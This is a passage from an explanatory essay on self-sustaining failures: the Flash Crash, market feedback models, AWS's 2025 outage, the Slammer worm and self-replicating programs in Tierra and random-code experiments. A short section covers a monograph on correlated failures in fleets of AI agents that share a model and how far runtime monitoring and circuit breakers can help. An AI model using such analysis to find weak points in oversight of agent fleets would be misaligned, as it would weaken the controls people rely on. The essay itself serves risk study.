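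Crypto trades around the clock on many separate exchanges, and no authority can halt them all at once. If one exchange had paused, trading would have continued on the others, as it did with Accenture's shares. The cascade was largely self-limiting, because each forced sale left one fewer position to sell. Prices partly recovered, but traders whose positions the exchanges had already closed did not benefit.

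The comparison does not prove that a pause would have prevented the losses. The tariff threat was real news and crypto traders had borrowed heavily, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

### The harm on 6 May

The main American indices closed about 3% down on the day, a smaller loss than just before the crash. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98% of all shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, many of them from ordinary investors' stop orders. Trades at half the 2:40 price were not cancelled, so those sellers had to accept their losses.

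The crash did much less damage than one might expect from its speed, partly because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They used only the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held few contracts. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. An account stayed in its group on 6 May even if it behaved differently that day.

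For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before. If the high-frequency traders had reacted to the crash in a new way, this relationship would have shifted as prices fell. It hardly did. Only one of their coefficients on price changes differed significantly from its usual value, and a joint test found no significant change. For the market makers, the relationship did shift significantly.

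The test indicates that the high-frequency traders behaved as usual, but their usual behavior could still have contributed to the crash. The relays in Spain also operated as they were set to. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders habitually trade just ahead of price changes. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of aggressive purchases, which accept a standing offer instead of waiting for a seller. Their share rose to 58% among the last 100 contracts before a price rise, and the pattern for sales was similar. Such trading may do little harm when there are plenty of offers, but in a thin market it uses up the last ones.

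The published paper draws no conclusions about cause, because prices and holdings influence each other. In a 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", which is probably the fairest reading of the evidence. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the period, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 however they had traded.

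### The large order and the spoofer

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied responsibility. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm as saying that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, and that the E-mini had risen during part of its sale. CME Group (2010) said the order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was being executed.

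Volume is a poor measure of the order's weight, though, because it counts the same contract each time someone passes it on. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than the gap of about 30,000. But the program sold faster after the pause, yet the price rose, so the order can explain the crash only in combination with the state of the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

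Accounts also differ on how the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately and only waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

In 2015 the US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in west London, had used a program that placed large orders to sell E-minis and moved or cancelled them before anyone could accept. This practice, known as "spoofing", gave the impression of heavy selling. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC, his orders on 6 May at times made up a fifth or more of all standing offers to sell.

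Sarao intended to deceive other traders and profit from moving prices, which is different from intending to crash the market. He is also unlikely to have been the main cause, because he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His orders may have helped weaken the market beforehand.

The programs that drove the fall followed rules and, unlike pricing programs that learn to collude, did not need to learn from results. But people chose those rules, and the market makers and risk managers changed their behaviour as the crash developed. The market as a whole did not act as an agent. The participants pursued their own goals, and their combined behaviour did not adapt to keep the fall going or to get around the trading pause.

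### Measuring how much trading feeds on itself

If the market was already close to a loop gain of 1, it matters less who supplied the first push. A statistical model called the Hawkes process offers a way to estimate this. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks that set off further aftershocks. In a market the events can be trades or changes in price, and each one temporarily raises the chance of more:

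$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} h(t - t_i)$$

Here λ(t) is the rate of events at time t, and μ is the rate of events due to outside causes such as news. The function h gives the extra rate due to an event at an earlier time $t_i$. This extra rate usually decreases over time.

Adding up h over all later times gives the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. This ratio plays the role of loop gain, so by Roe's formula an outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) events on average, including itself. Earlier events trigger a fraction n of all events. At n = 0.7, for example, each piece of news leads to an average of 3.3 events, and 70% of all events are triggered by earlier ones.

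Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's price between 1998 and 2010, measured as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. They estimated that the self-generated share of these changes rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007 on, with outside information causing the rest. They connected this rise with the growth of automated trading.

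*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) found no such rise and estimated that the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues fitted two months of data at a time and found that the influence fades much more slowly and can last for days.

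To explain the difference, they generated artificial data in which n was always 1 and only the speed of the quickest reactions changed from year to year, as it had in the market. When they analysed this data with their predecessors' method, it wrongly gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily from 1998, much like the published result.

A short window misses slow reactions, so the measured ratio can rise when the quickest reactions get faster, even if the true ratio stays the same. In the decay that Hardiman and colleagues fitted, the share of an event's influence that arrives after time T is roughly (τ/T)^0.15, where τ is the time the quickest reactions take. With a 30-minute window, about 32% of the influence arrives too late to be counted if τ is one second, but only 16% if τ is a hundredth of a second. The measured ratio therefore rises from about 0.68 to 0.84.

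This is a strong criticism of the claim that automation made markets more self-driven overall. Hardiman and colleagues do accept the narrower claim that short-term feedback has increased. On their account, the market was already close to the critical point when trading was much slower, and computers mainly reduced the time people had to step in. That makes the market more tightly coupled even if its loop gain is the same.

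Neither estimate directly measures the danger of a crash. Filimonov and Sornette's model counts price changes without regard to their size or direction, so it can't distinguish a burst of tiny movements up and down from a collapse. Both estimates also assume that news arrives at a steady rate, apart from the normal rhythm of the day. If news comes in clusters, its effects can be wrongly counted as feedback. Filimonov and Sornette also reported early signs of the Flash Crash in their ratio, but Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on that claim. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) treats how best to estimate the ratio as a matter of debate, but credits Filimonov and Sornette with making the question measurable.

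### AI agents that share a model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the same mathematics to populations of AI agents. It considers a "fleet" of agents that run on the same AI model and take actions with real consequences. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

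With many agents, the Hawkes model needs a table instead of a single branching ratio. For each pair of agents, the table gives the average number of actions by one that an action by the other directly triggers. Cascades die out if the table's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. When every agent affects all agents equally, the spectral radius is the average number of actions that one action directly triggers across the whole fleet. If each action triggers an average of 0.04 further actions by every agent, including the one that took it, the total is 0.8 for 20 agents and cascades die out. For 30 agents it is 1.2 and cascades can grow. Examining the agents one by one would not reveal this difference, because each agent has the same effect on every other in both fleets.

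A cascade requires agents to influence one another, but agents that share a model can fail together even if they never interact. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing. In the worst 1% of cases, an average of about 4% of a fleet of 100 would fail, but only about 1.3% of a fleet of 10,000, because diversification reduces the risk. If instead the shared model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every agent fail, the whole fleet fails in the worst 1% of cases, whatever its size. Nagaraj and Lee call this shared risk a floor that adding agents cannot lower.

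Dividing a fleet into separate groups, or making the agents less alike, can stop failures from spreading. The minimum level of harm falls only if designers prevent the harmful action in advance or reduce the dependence on one model. If agents defer to one another, harm multiplies across the fleet, and if they defer more under stress, they can fail together even when the shared model has no flaw.

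Nagaraj and Lee are also sceptical of circuit breakers. They argue that monitoring and intervening while the agents are running cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. This argument assumes that a review cannot catch the irreversible action before it takes effect, and that assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A pause may still help where a review can catch the action. The E-mini pause was useful even after the price had fallen by more than 5%, because the price could rise again.

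The monograph's parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee name calibration against real deployments as the main open problem. They derive the conditions under which a fleet would be dangerous, but nobody yet has the numbers needed to tell whether any fleet now trading meets them, or how much weight to give the monograph.

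## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a software fault left a database in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres without an internet address. Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted nearly twelve hours more. Most of the machines were running throughout, but the work of recovering kept the systems that managed them overloaded. Spain's grid, by contrast, had stayed down because most power plants need outside electricity to start.

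Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies, reconstructed the night in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). The main events, in Pacific time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address disappears |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, but the system that manages servers becomes overloaded |
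| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers can start again, but many lack network settings |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop health checks from automatically removing capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main services have recovered |

### How the address disappeared

Customers and many of AWS's own services store and look up data in a database called DynamoDB. A computer finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied those plans to DNS, so that updates would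 continue if one copy failed.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting very old ones. Just then the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and this removed all the IP addresses listed under the main address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them.

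Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two processes act. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) describes a conference talk in which Craig Howard of AWS analysed it. Five mechanisms contributed, including the spare Enactors and the clean-up of old plans, and all five exist to make the system more reliable. After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the system and found that the original design did not contain the race. Incremental changes made later had introduced it, so even a rigorous check of the original design would have missed it.

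No feedback loop kept the address missing. The automation was stuck, and the problem ended when engineers restored the records.

### How the server manager became overloaded

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has an internal server manager that holds a "lease" on each physical machine. The manager has to check in with each machine every few minutes to keep its lease, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB's address was missing, leases across the region gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

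When DynamoDB returned, the server manager began to renew the leases. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The longer queue caused longer waits and more timeouts. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse" and says the server manager could make no further progress.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers first tried several other measures. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and restarted selected server manager machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

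### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is a failed state that a feedback loop sustains after the original trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a shared explanation for outages that look quite different. Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

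*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A brief fault slows the service until every request times out. The programs that sent the requests retry each one once, so 1,400 requests now arrive every second. Engineers repair the fault and restore capacity to 1,000, but the queue still grows by 400 a second. Requests keep timing out, so the programs keep retrying. The service is working at full capacity, but almost all its answers arrive after the programs have stopped waiting.

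The service can recover only if the new requests fit within its capacity even when each one arrives twice. If x is the number of new requests a second, this means

$$2x < 1000, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 500$$

In general, the threshold is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load. With two retries per request, the threshold falls to about 333. If programs retry without limit, no load is safe.

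A load of 700 is therefore harmless while the service is healthy but too much once it is overloaded. In the range between 500 and 1,000, which Huang and colleagues call "vulnerable", the outcome depends on what happened earlier. A small shock dies out, while a larger or longer one can start a loop that sustains itself. Roe's simple formula cannot show this because it assumes the loop gain is the same for small and large disturbances.

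Even if new requests fall to just below 500 a second, the wait may still be long, because the service also has to clear its backlog. After five minutes of overload, the queue in this example holds 120,000 requests. At 400 new requests a second, 800 arrive in total, and the spare capacity of 200 clears the queue in ten minutes. At 490, clearing it takes 100 minutes.

Operators usually accept the risk because staying in the safe range is expensive. Staying below 500 would leave half of this service's capacity idle. Huang and colleagues give another example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of the requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

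To find out how common such failures are, the same researchers searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. They classified at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade as metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Many reports lacked detail, so the classification relied partly on judgement. Companies also mostly publish reports on their worst outages. The count is good evidence that metastable failures cause serious outages, but little evidence of how often they occur in small systems.

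One of the four AWS cases was a DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States on 20 September 2015. Engineers ended it by pausing some of the database's internal operations and adding capacity, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*.

### Is overload the cause or a symptom?

Five months before the 2025 outage, researchers at AWS, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a Max Planck institute in Germany published a way to predict such failures. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Senders waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5.

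The server stayed stuck for the remaining 30 minutes of the run when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, so an answer arrives long after the sender has given up. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the sender's time limit. The longer queue lets the server accumulate work that has already become useless, although it seems safer because it turns fewer requests away.

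Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the underlying fault is that parts which would each recover well alone disturb one another when connected, and that overload is only a symptom. A program that receives no answer retries in case its message was lost, and a server works through its queue in order. Each behaviour is sensible alone, but together they leave the server spending its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

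If the server handles original requests before retries, the failure can disappear without anyone reducing the load. The threshold of 500 assumes that the server gives retries the same priority as new requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues demonstrated the retry problem in a simple simulation with unlimited retries, and real services are more complicated. They also describe a gaming company where the number of active servers kept rising and falling, which the overload explanation does not cover. Their evidence for that case is an internal report, so outsiders cannot check it.

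AWS's server manager fits either account. The trigger ended at 2:25, but the manager was still stuck almost two hours later. It remains unclear only whether the queue would eventually have cleared by itself, because the engineers reasonably intervened instead of waiting.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

Once the leases were back, EC2 could start servers again, but another internal system had to send each one its network settings. That system had its own backlog, so many new servers started without a working connection.

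The outage affected the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads incoming traffic across a customer's machines. Its health checks remove machines that do not respond. The health-check system brought new servers into use before their settings had arrived. Healthy equipment then failed checks, passed a little later and failed again. Each change removed capacity from the list of addresses receiving traffic or put it back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered a stronger safeguard that directed traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load.

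The relays in Spain had a similar weakness. Disconnecting one faulty machine protects the rest if they have spare capacity, but applying the same rule during a widespread problem makes it worse. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy machines returned to service. Network settings were still arriving late, so it is unknown whether this loop would have continued once the delays ended.

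Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand, also lost servers after failed health checks and could not easily replace them while EC2 was impaired. AWS had to hold back some of Lambda's work so that the most urgent requests could still be handled.

### How far the harm spread

The outage disrupted 141 AWS services, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that, outside AWS, it interrupted Amazon Music and took down the messaging service Signal for hours. Amazon's shopping site and its voice assistant Alexa also had problems, according to DW (2025). Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

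Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 11 million reports about over 2,500 companies, according to Salina Post (2025). About 3 million came from the United States, according to CBS News. These figures count reports, and one person can file several. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an estimate by the cloud-risk firm Parametrix that US companies had $500–650 million in direct losses.

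The harm spread so far because many companies depend on AWS, and many AWS services depend on DynamoDB. AWS has 38% of the cloud infrastructure market, according to figures from the research firm Gartner quoted by CBS News. AWS is the kind of hub that made large cascades more likely in Watts's model, but the dependence here was mostly one-way. A shop that cannot reach its database goes offline without necessarily damaging the database, so much of the harm came from shared dependence on one supplier and did not require feedback.

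AWS divides its cloud into separate regions partly to contain failures, and this largely worked. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were late. But some services in other regions depended on Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not use some logins anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

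AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but it then blocked legitimate customers because a system that supplied account information was returning invalid responses. Engineers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for invalid responses.

### Persistence and adaptation

When a failure outlasts its cause and several attempts to end it, we can test whether something is resisting repair by trying a countermeasure that is new to the system. An agent determined to keep the servers unavailable would have looked for another way to do so once engineers had limited the work and emptied the queues. The overloaded system recovered instead, because its parts kept following the same rules as before, and those rules led to recovery when the queues were short.

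The failed attempts before 4:14 are weak evidence of resistance, because the right kind of remedy can still fail if it is too small. In the earlier example, reducing new requests from 700 to 600 still leaves 1,200 arriving each second, and the queue keeps growing. Engineers at Twitter had a similar problem when a load test on a busy day triggered a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues report that the engineers reduced the load three times, but the share of successful requests stayed below target until they restarted the service.

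Part of the definition of network-level agency does fit. If new users gradually replaced everyone sending requests to an overloaded service, and their programs retried in the same way, the overload would continue, just as a traffic jam can persist as cars enter and leave it. But network-level agency also requires goal-directed behaviour, and nothing in the loop selects actions because they keep the service down.

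Farahbakhsh and colleagues model the parts as systems that return to a good state after a shock, so the parts could be said to have goals in the limited sense that a thermostat does. In a metastable failure, however, every part is away from its own good state, which makes the collective result a poor candidate for a goal of either the parts or the whole.

A failure that can adapt can be more dangerous than one that only persists. Persistence alone can make an outage long and expensive, but a countermeasure that breaks the loop will work again under the same conditions. If the failure can adapt, the same countermeasure may stop working, as with the resistant RNA in Spiegelman's test tube.

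The programs in Northern Virginia followed fixed rules, and people had to break the deadlock at each stage. They had far more time than the grid operators in Spain because the systems were less tightly coupled, but the complexity slowed their work. They took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DynamoDB's address records. According to Surfing Complexity, so many alarms went off that they took 15 minutes to find the informative one. Limiting new work then helped, much as the trading pause did in the Flash Crash.

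AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, test how the server manager recovers, and make the system that distributes network settings accept less new work as its queue grows. The old loop cannot adapt to get around these measures, but engineers can accidentally create a new one when they next improve the system, as they did with the race condition. Bronson and colleagues wrote that protecting systems against metastable failures that nobody has yet identified is an open problem.

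## Computer programs that copy themselves

A computer worm spreads from machine to machine by sending out copies of itself, whereas in a metastable cloud failure the requests multiply but the programs do not. A worm is therefore a replicator, meaning something that causes more copies of itself to exist. Replicators can add selection to feedback if their copies vary, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates. The Slammer worm of 2003 copied itself without varying, so it shows how much harm copying can do without selection.

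### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received one did the same. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had taken about 37 minutes to double.

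Each early copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so a copy would find a new one roughly every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of copies would double in about 10 seconds, which is close to the measured doubling time.

Growth like this cannot last, because the worm runs out of machines to infect. The standard description is logistic growth:

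$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here N is the number of infected machines, K is the number that could be infected, and r is the initial growth rate, about 0.08 per second for Slammer. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the copies that reach a vulnerable machine reach one that is already infected, so each infected machine produces new infections at half the original rate. When 90% are infected, the rate is a tenth of the original.

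By this equation, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of its 75,000 targets in under three minutes. The worm took up to ten minutes to infect more than 90% of them. The data fitted the logistic curve closely until about three minutes after the start, when the worm's traffic suddenly levelled off at 55 million attempts a second. At the early rate per copy, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million attempts a second. The copies had filled many of the network links they shared, and some networks had failed under the load. A new copy on a full link mostly took capacity from the copies already using it.

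Slammer therefore limited its own spread by using up both the uninfected machines and the network's capacity. The worm carried no instructions to harm anything, so most of the damage came from the full links. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, lists cancelled flights, interference with elections, and failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network. In Bellevue, Washington, data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service failed. Many sites lost their connections altogether, although most of the Internet's main carriers seem to have remained stable.

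Within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the network but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was unusually easy because the worm's traffic was simple to recognise and little other important traffic resembled it. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used a more heavily used type of traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. Microsoft had released a patch before the weakness became public, so the owners of the infected machines could have prevented the outbreak by installing it, but they had no realistic chance of stopping the worm once it began to spread.

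Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that picks addresses, so each copy could reach only some of the Internet. The program copied itself exactly, so every copy had both mistakes and nothing in the outbreak could correct them.

### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote that worms and computer viruses can replicate but, fortunately, cannot evolve. He wanted programs that could do both, so he built a simulated computer called Tierra to run them.

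Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which could measure its own length, reserve a block of memory of that size, copy itself into the block and start the copy running. The programs took turns using the processor. When memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made errors were moved closer to deletion. The system also flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray did not give the programs a task or score their performance.

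The ancestor's descendants filled the memory after the system had executed about 400,000 instructions. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced how a single changed bit could produce one. The ancestor found its own parts by searching for short patterns of markers. The change turned the pattern at the start of its copying routine into the pattern for the end of the program. A program with this fault measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine.

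The shortened offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra's programs could run, though not overwrite, one another's code. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found and used one in a nearby ancestor. This parasite had less to copy than its host, so it reproduced faster. Once hosts became scarce, many parasites had no routine within reach and died out, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much like predators and prey.

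Other forms followed as the parasites changed what it took to survive:

| Program | Length in instructions | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Survived while the 45-instruction parasite died out |
| New parasite | 51 | Persisted alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Made parasites copy it instead of themselves |
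| Social program | 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Took control when one social program passed it to the next |

Ray tested some of these relationships by placing chosen programs in a fresh memory with mutation switched off or controlled. The resistant host quickly eliminated the first parasite. Fourteen close relatives of the 51-instruction parasite also failed against this host, but the 51-instruction parasite itself entered a stable cycle with it. As with the resistant RNA in Spiegelman's test tube, a variant could persist despite a defence that stopped most others.

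Evolution also made the programs faster. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports improvements by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours. The smallest program to emerge had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

None of these programs chose an action by predicting its effects. The first parasite was a copying accident that worked because of the code in its neighbours. Ray, however, deliberately wrote the ancestor and designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs find code by matching patterns instead of by numerical addresses. Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break a program, and Ray thought such code might not support much evolution. This design also kept Tierra safe, because its programs were only data on the real computer. Ray feared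 that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra started with a working replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one could arise without anyone writing it.

The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions, which could move a reading or writing position, copy a byte, add or subtract one, or form a loop. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, and ran the result as one program. It then separated the halves and put them back. Because a running program could overwrite both halves, the programs altered themselves and each other, with no score or target to guide the changes.

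A soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes, so the team looked for a sudden change in how well the soup compressed. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and in a few runs the change came almost immediately. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the replicator appeared around round 2,355.

Replicators present from the start appear to have been far too rare to explain the 40%. The team stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, enough time for an existing replicator to spread, and only three soups had changed. When the team added one hand-written replicator to each soup, 22% changed in the same time. At that rate, three changed soups suggest that roughly 14 of the 1,000 random soups began with a replicator.

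Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also switched off random mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings, and replicators still took over in about half the runs. They concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other, not because of lucky starting bytes or random mutation.

Whether replicators arose depended on the programming language. In a variant of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, almost every soup changed within 1,000 rounds. Replicators also arose in a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, and better ones later displaced them. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions, although a hand-written replicator often took over when the team added one. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which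 may be too long to arise by chance.

### How much did interaction contribute?

Two years later, two members of the team and three new co-authors revised part of this account in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a paper named after the experiment's programming language. They used a new test that detects a replicator before it spreads. The test runs a program next to random bytes for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether at least 48 of the program's 64 bytes survive. It can therefore detect replicators that would soon have died out.

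They compared the soup with simpler ways of producing programs:

| How new programs arose | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same mix, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
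| Mutation of 1% of bytes at a time, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutation of 1% of bytes at a time, using the mix with 64 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. So with suitable bytes, random change finds a first replicator sooner than interaction does. Knierim and colleagues no longer regard interaction in this system as an unusually powerful search method. They repeated the experiments with several variants of the language and got very similar results.

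The correction is limited because people who knew how the language worked chose the successful mixtures of bytes. When all byte values were equally likely, as they were at the start of the original soup, mutation at a rate similar to the soup's own rate of change needed 88 times as many programs as interaction did. The 2024 comparison with plain random mutation therefore still has some force, but it doesn't show that interaction does anything a better random process couldn't do.

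Programs must still interact for one to take over the soup, because it spreads by copying itself over others. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that would have joined copied fragments into pieces more complex than a set limit. Replicators still emerged but no longer took over the soup. This suggests that the first replicators in this system did not require symbiogenesis, the merging of simpler replicators into a more complex one. It leaves open how useful symbiogenesis is as an argument about AI.

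Random search had already produced replicators among programs in the language Lisp, a finding that *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits to John Koza. The dispute is about which blind process produces replicators faster, and on either account no program in the soup had replication as a goal before the first replicator appeared.

### The error threshold

Selection depends on copying errors for variation, but above a certain rate, called the error threshold, errors destroy what selection has built up.

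Suppose that a program has L instructions and that each is copied wrongly with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is $(1-u)^L$, which is close to $e^{-uL}$ when u is small. Suppose also that the program leaves s copies for every one that a competitor leaves. Its perfect copies can keep their place in the population only if $s \times e^{-uL}$ is greater than 1, which gives

$$L < \frac{\ln(s)}{u}$$

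With an advantage of s = 2 and one error per hundred instructions (u = 0.01), the limit is about 69 instructions. With one error per million (u = 0.000001), it is about 693,000. Accuracy affects the limit much more than advantage does. Raising s from 2 to 4 only doubles the limit, while making copying a hundred times more accurate raises it a hundredfold.

The formula comes from work on the origin of life, where it posed a serious problem. In *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) note that at a 1% error rate, selection could maintain an RNA molecule of only about 100 units. The simple version of the formula assumes one favoured sequence, treats all others as equally inferior, and ignores errors that repair earlier ones. But some errors are harmless. For two RNA molecules that act as enzymes, the tolerable error rate rose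 from 3.3% to 5.3% and from 4.2% to 14.4% when the calculation required the molecule to keep its shape instead of its exact sequence.

*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that whether an error threshold exists, and where it lies, depends on how harmful the different errors are. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily kill the population. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) distinguish the loss of the favoured type, which other types may replace, from extinction through lethal errors.

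Programs in Tierra may have grown too long to survive their own copying errors. In two long runs, they grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and soon afterwards the whole community died. Ray saw that the last programs in one run had only sterile offspring, and suggested that the genomes had "melted". If there was one copying error per 1,000 instructions and intact programs reproduced twice as fast as mutants, selection could maintain programs of up to 693 instructions, close to the size at which the trouble began. This is consistent with an error threshold but does not establish it, because nobody measured the reproductive advantage, and at Ray's lower error rate of one in 2,500 the limit would be about 1,700.

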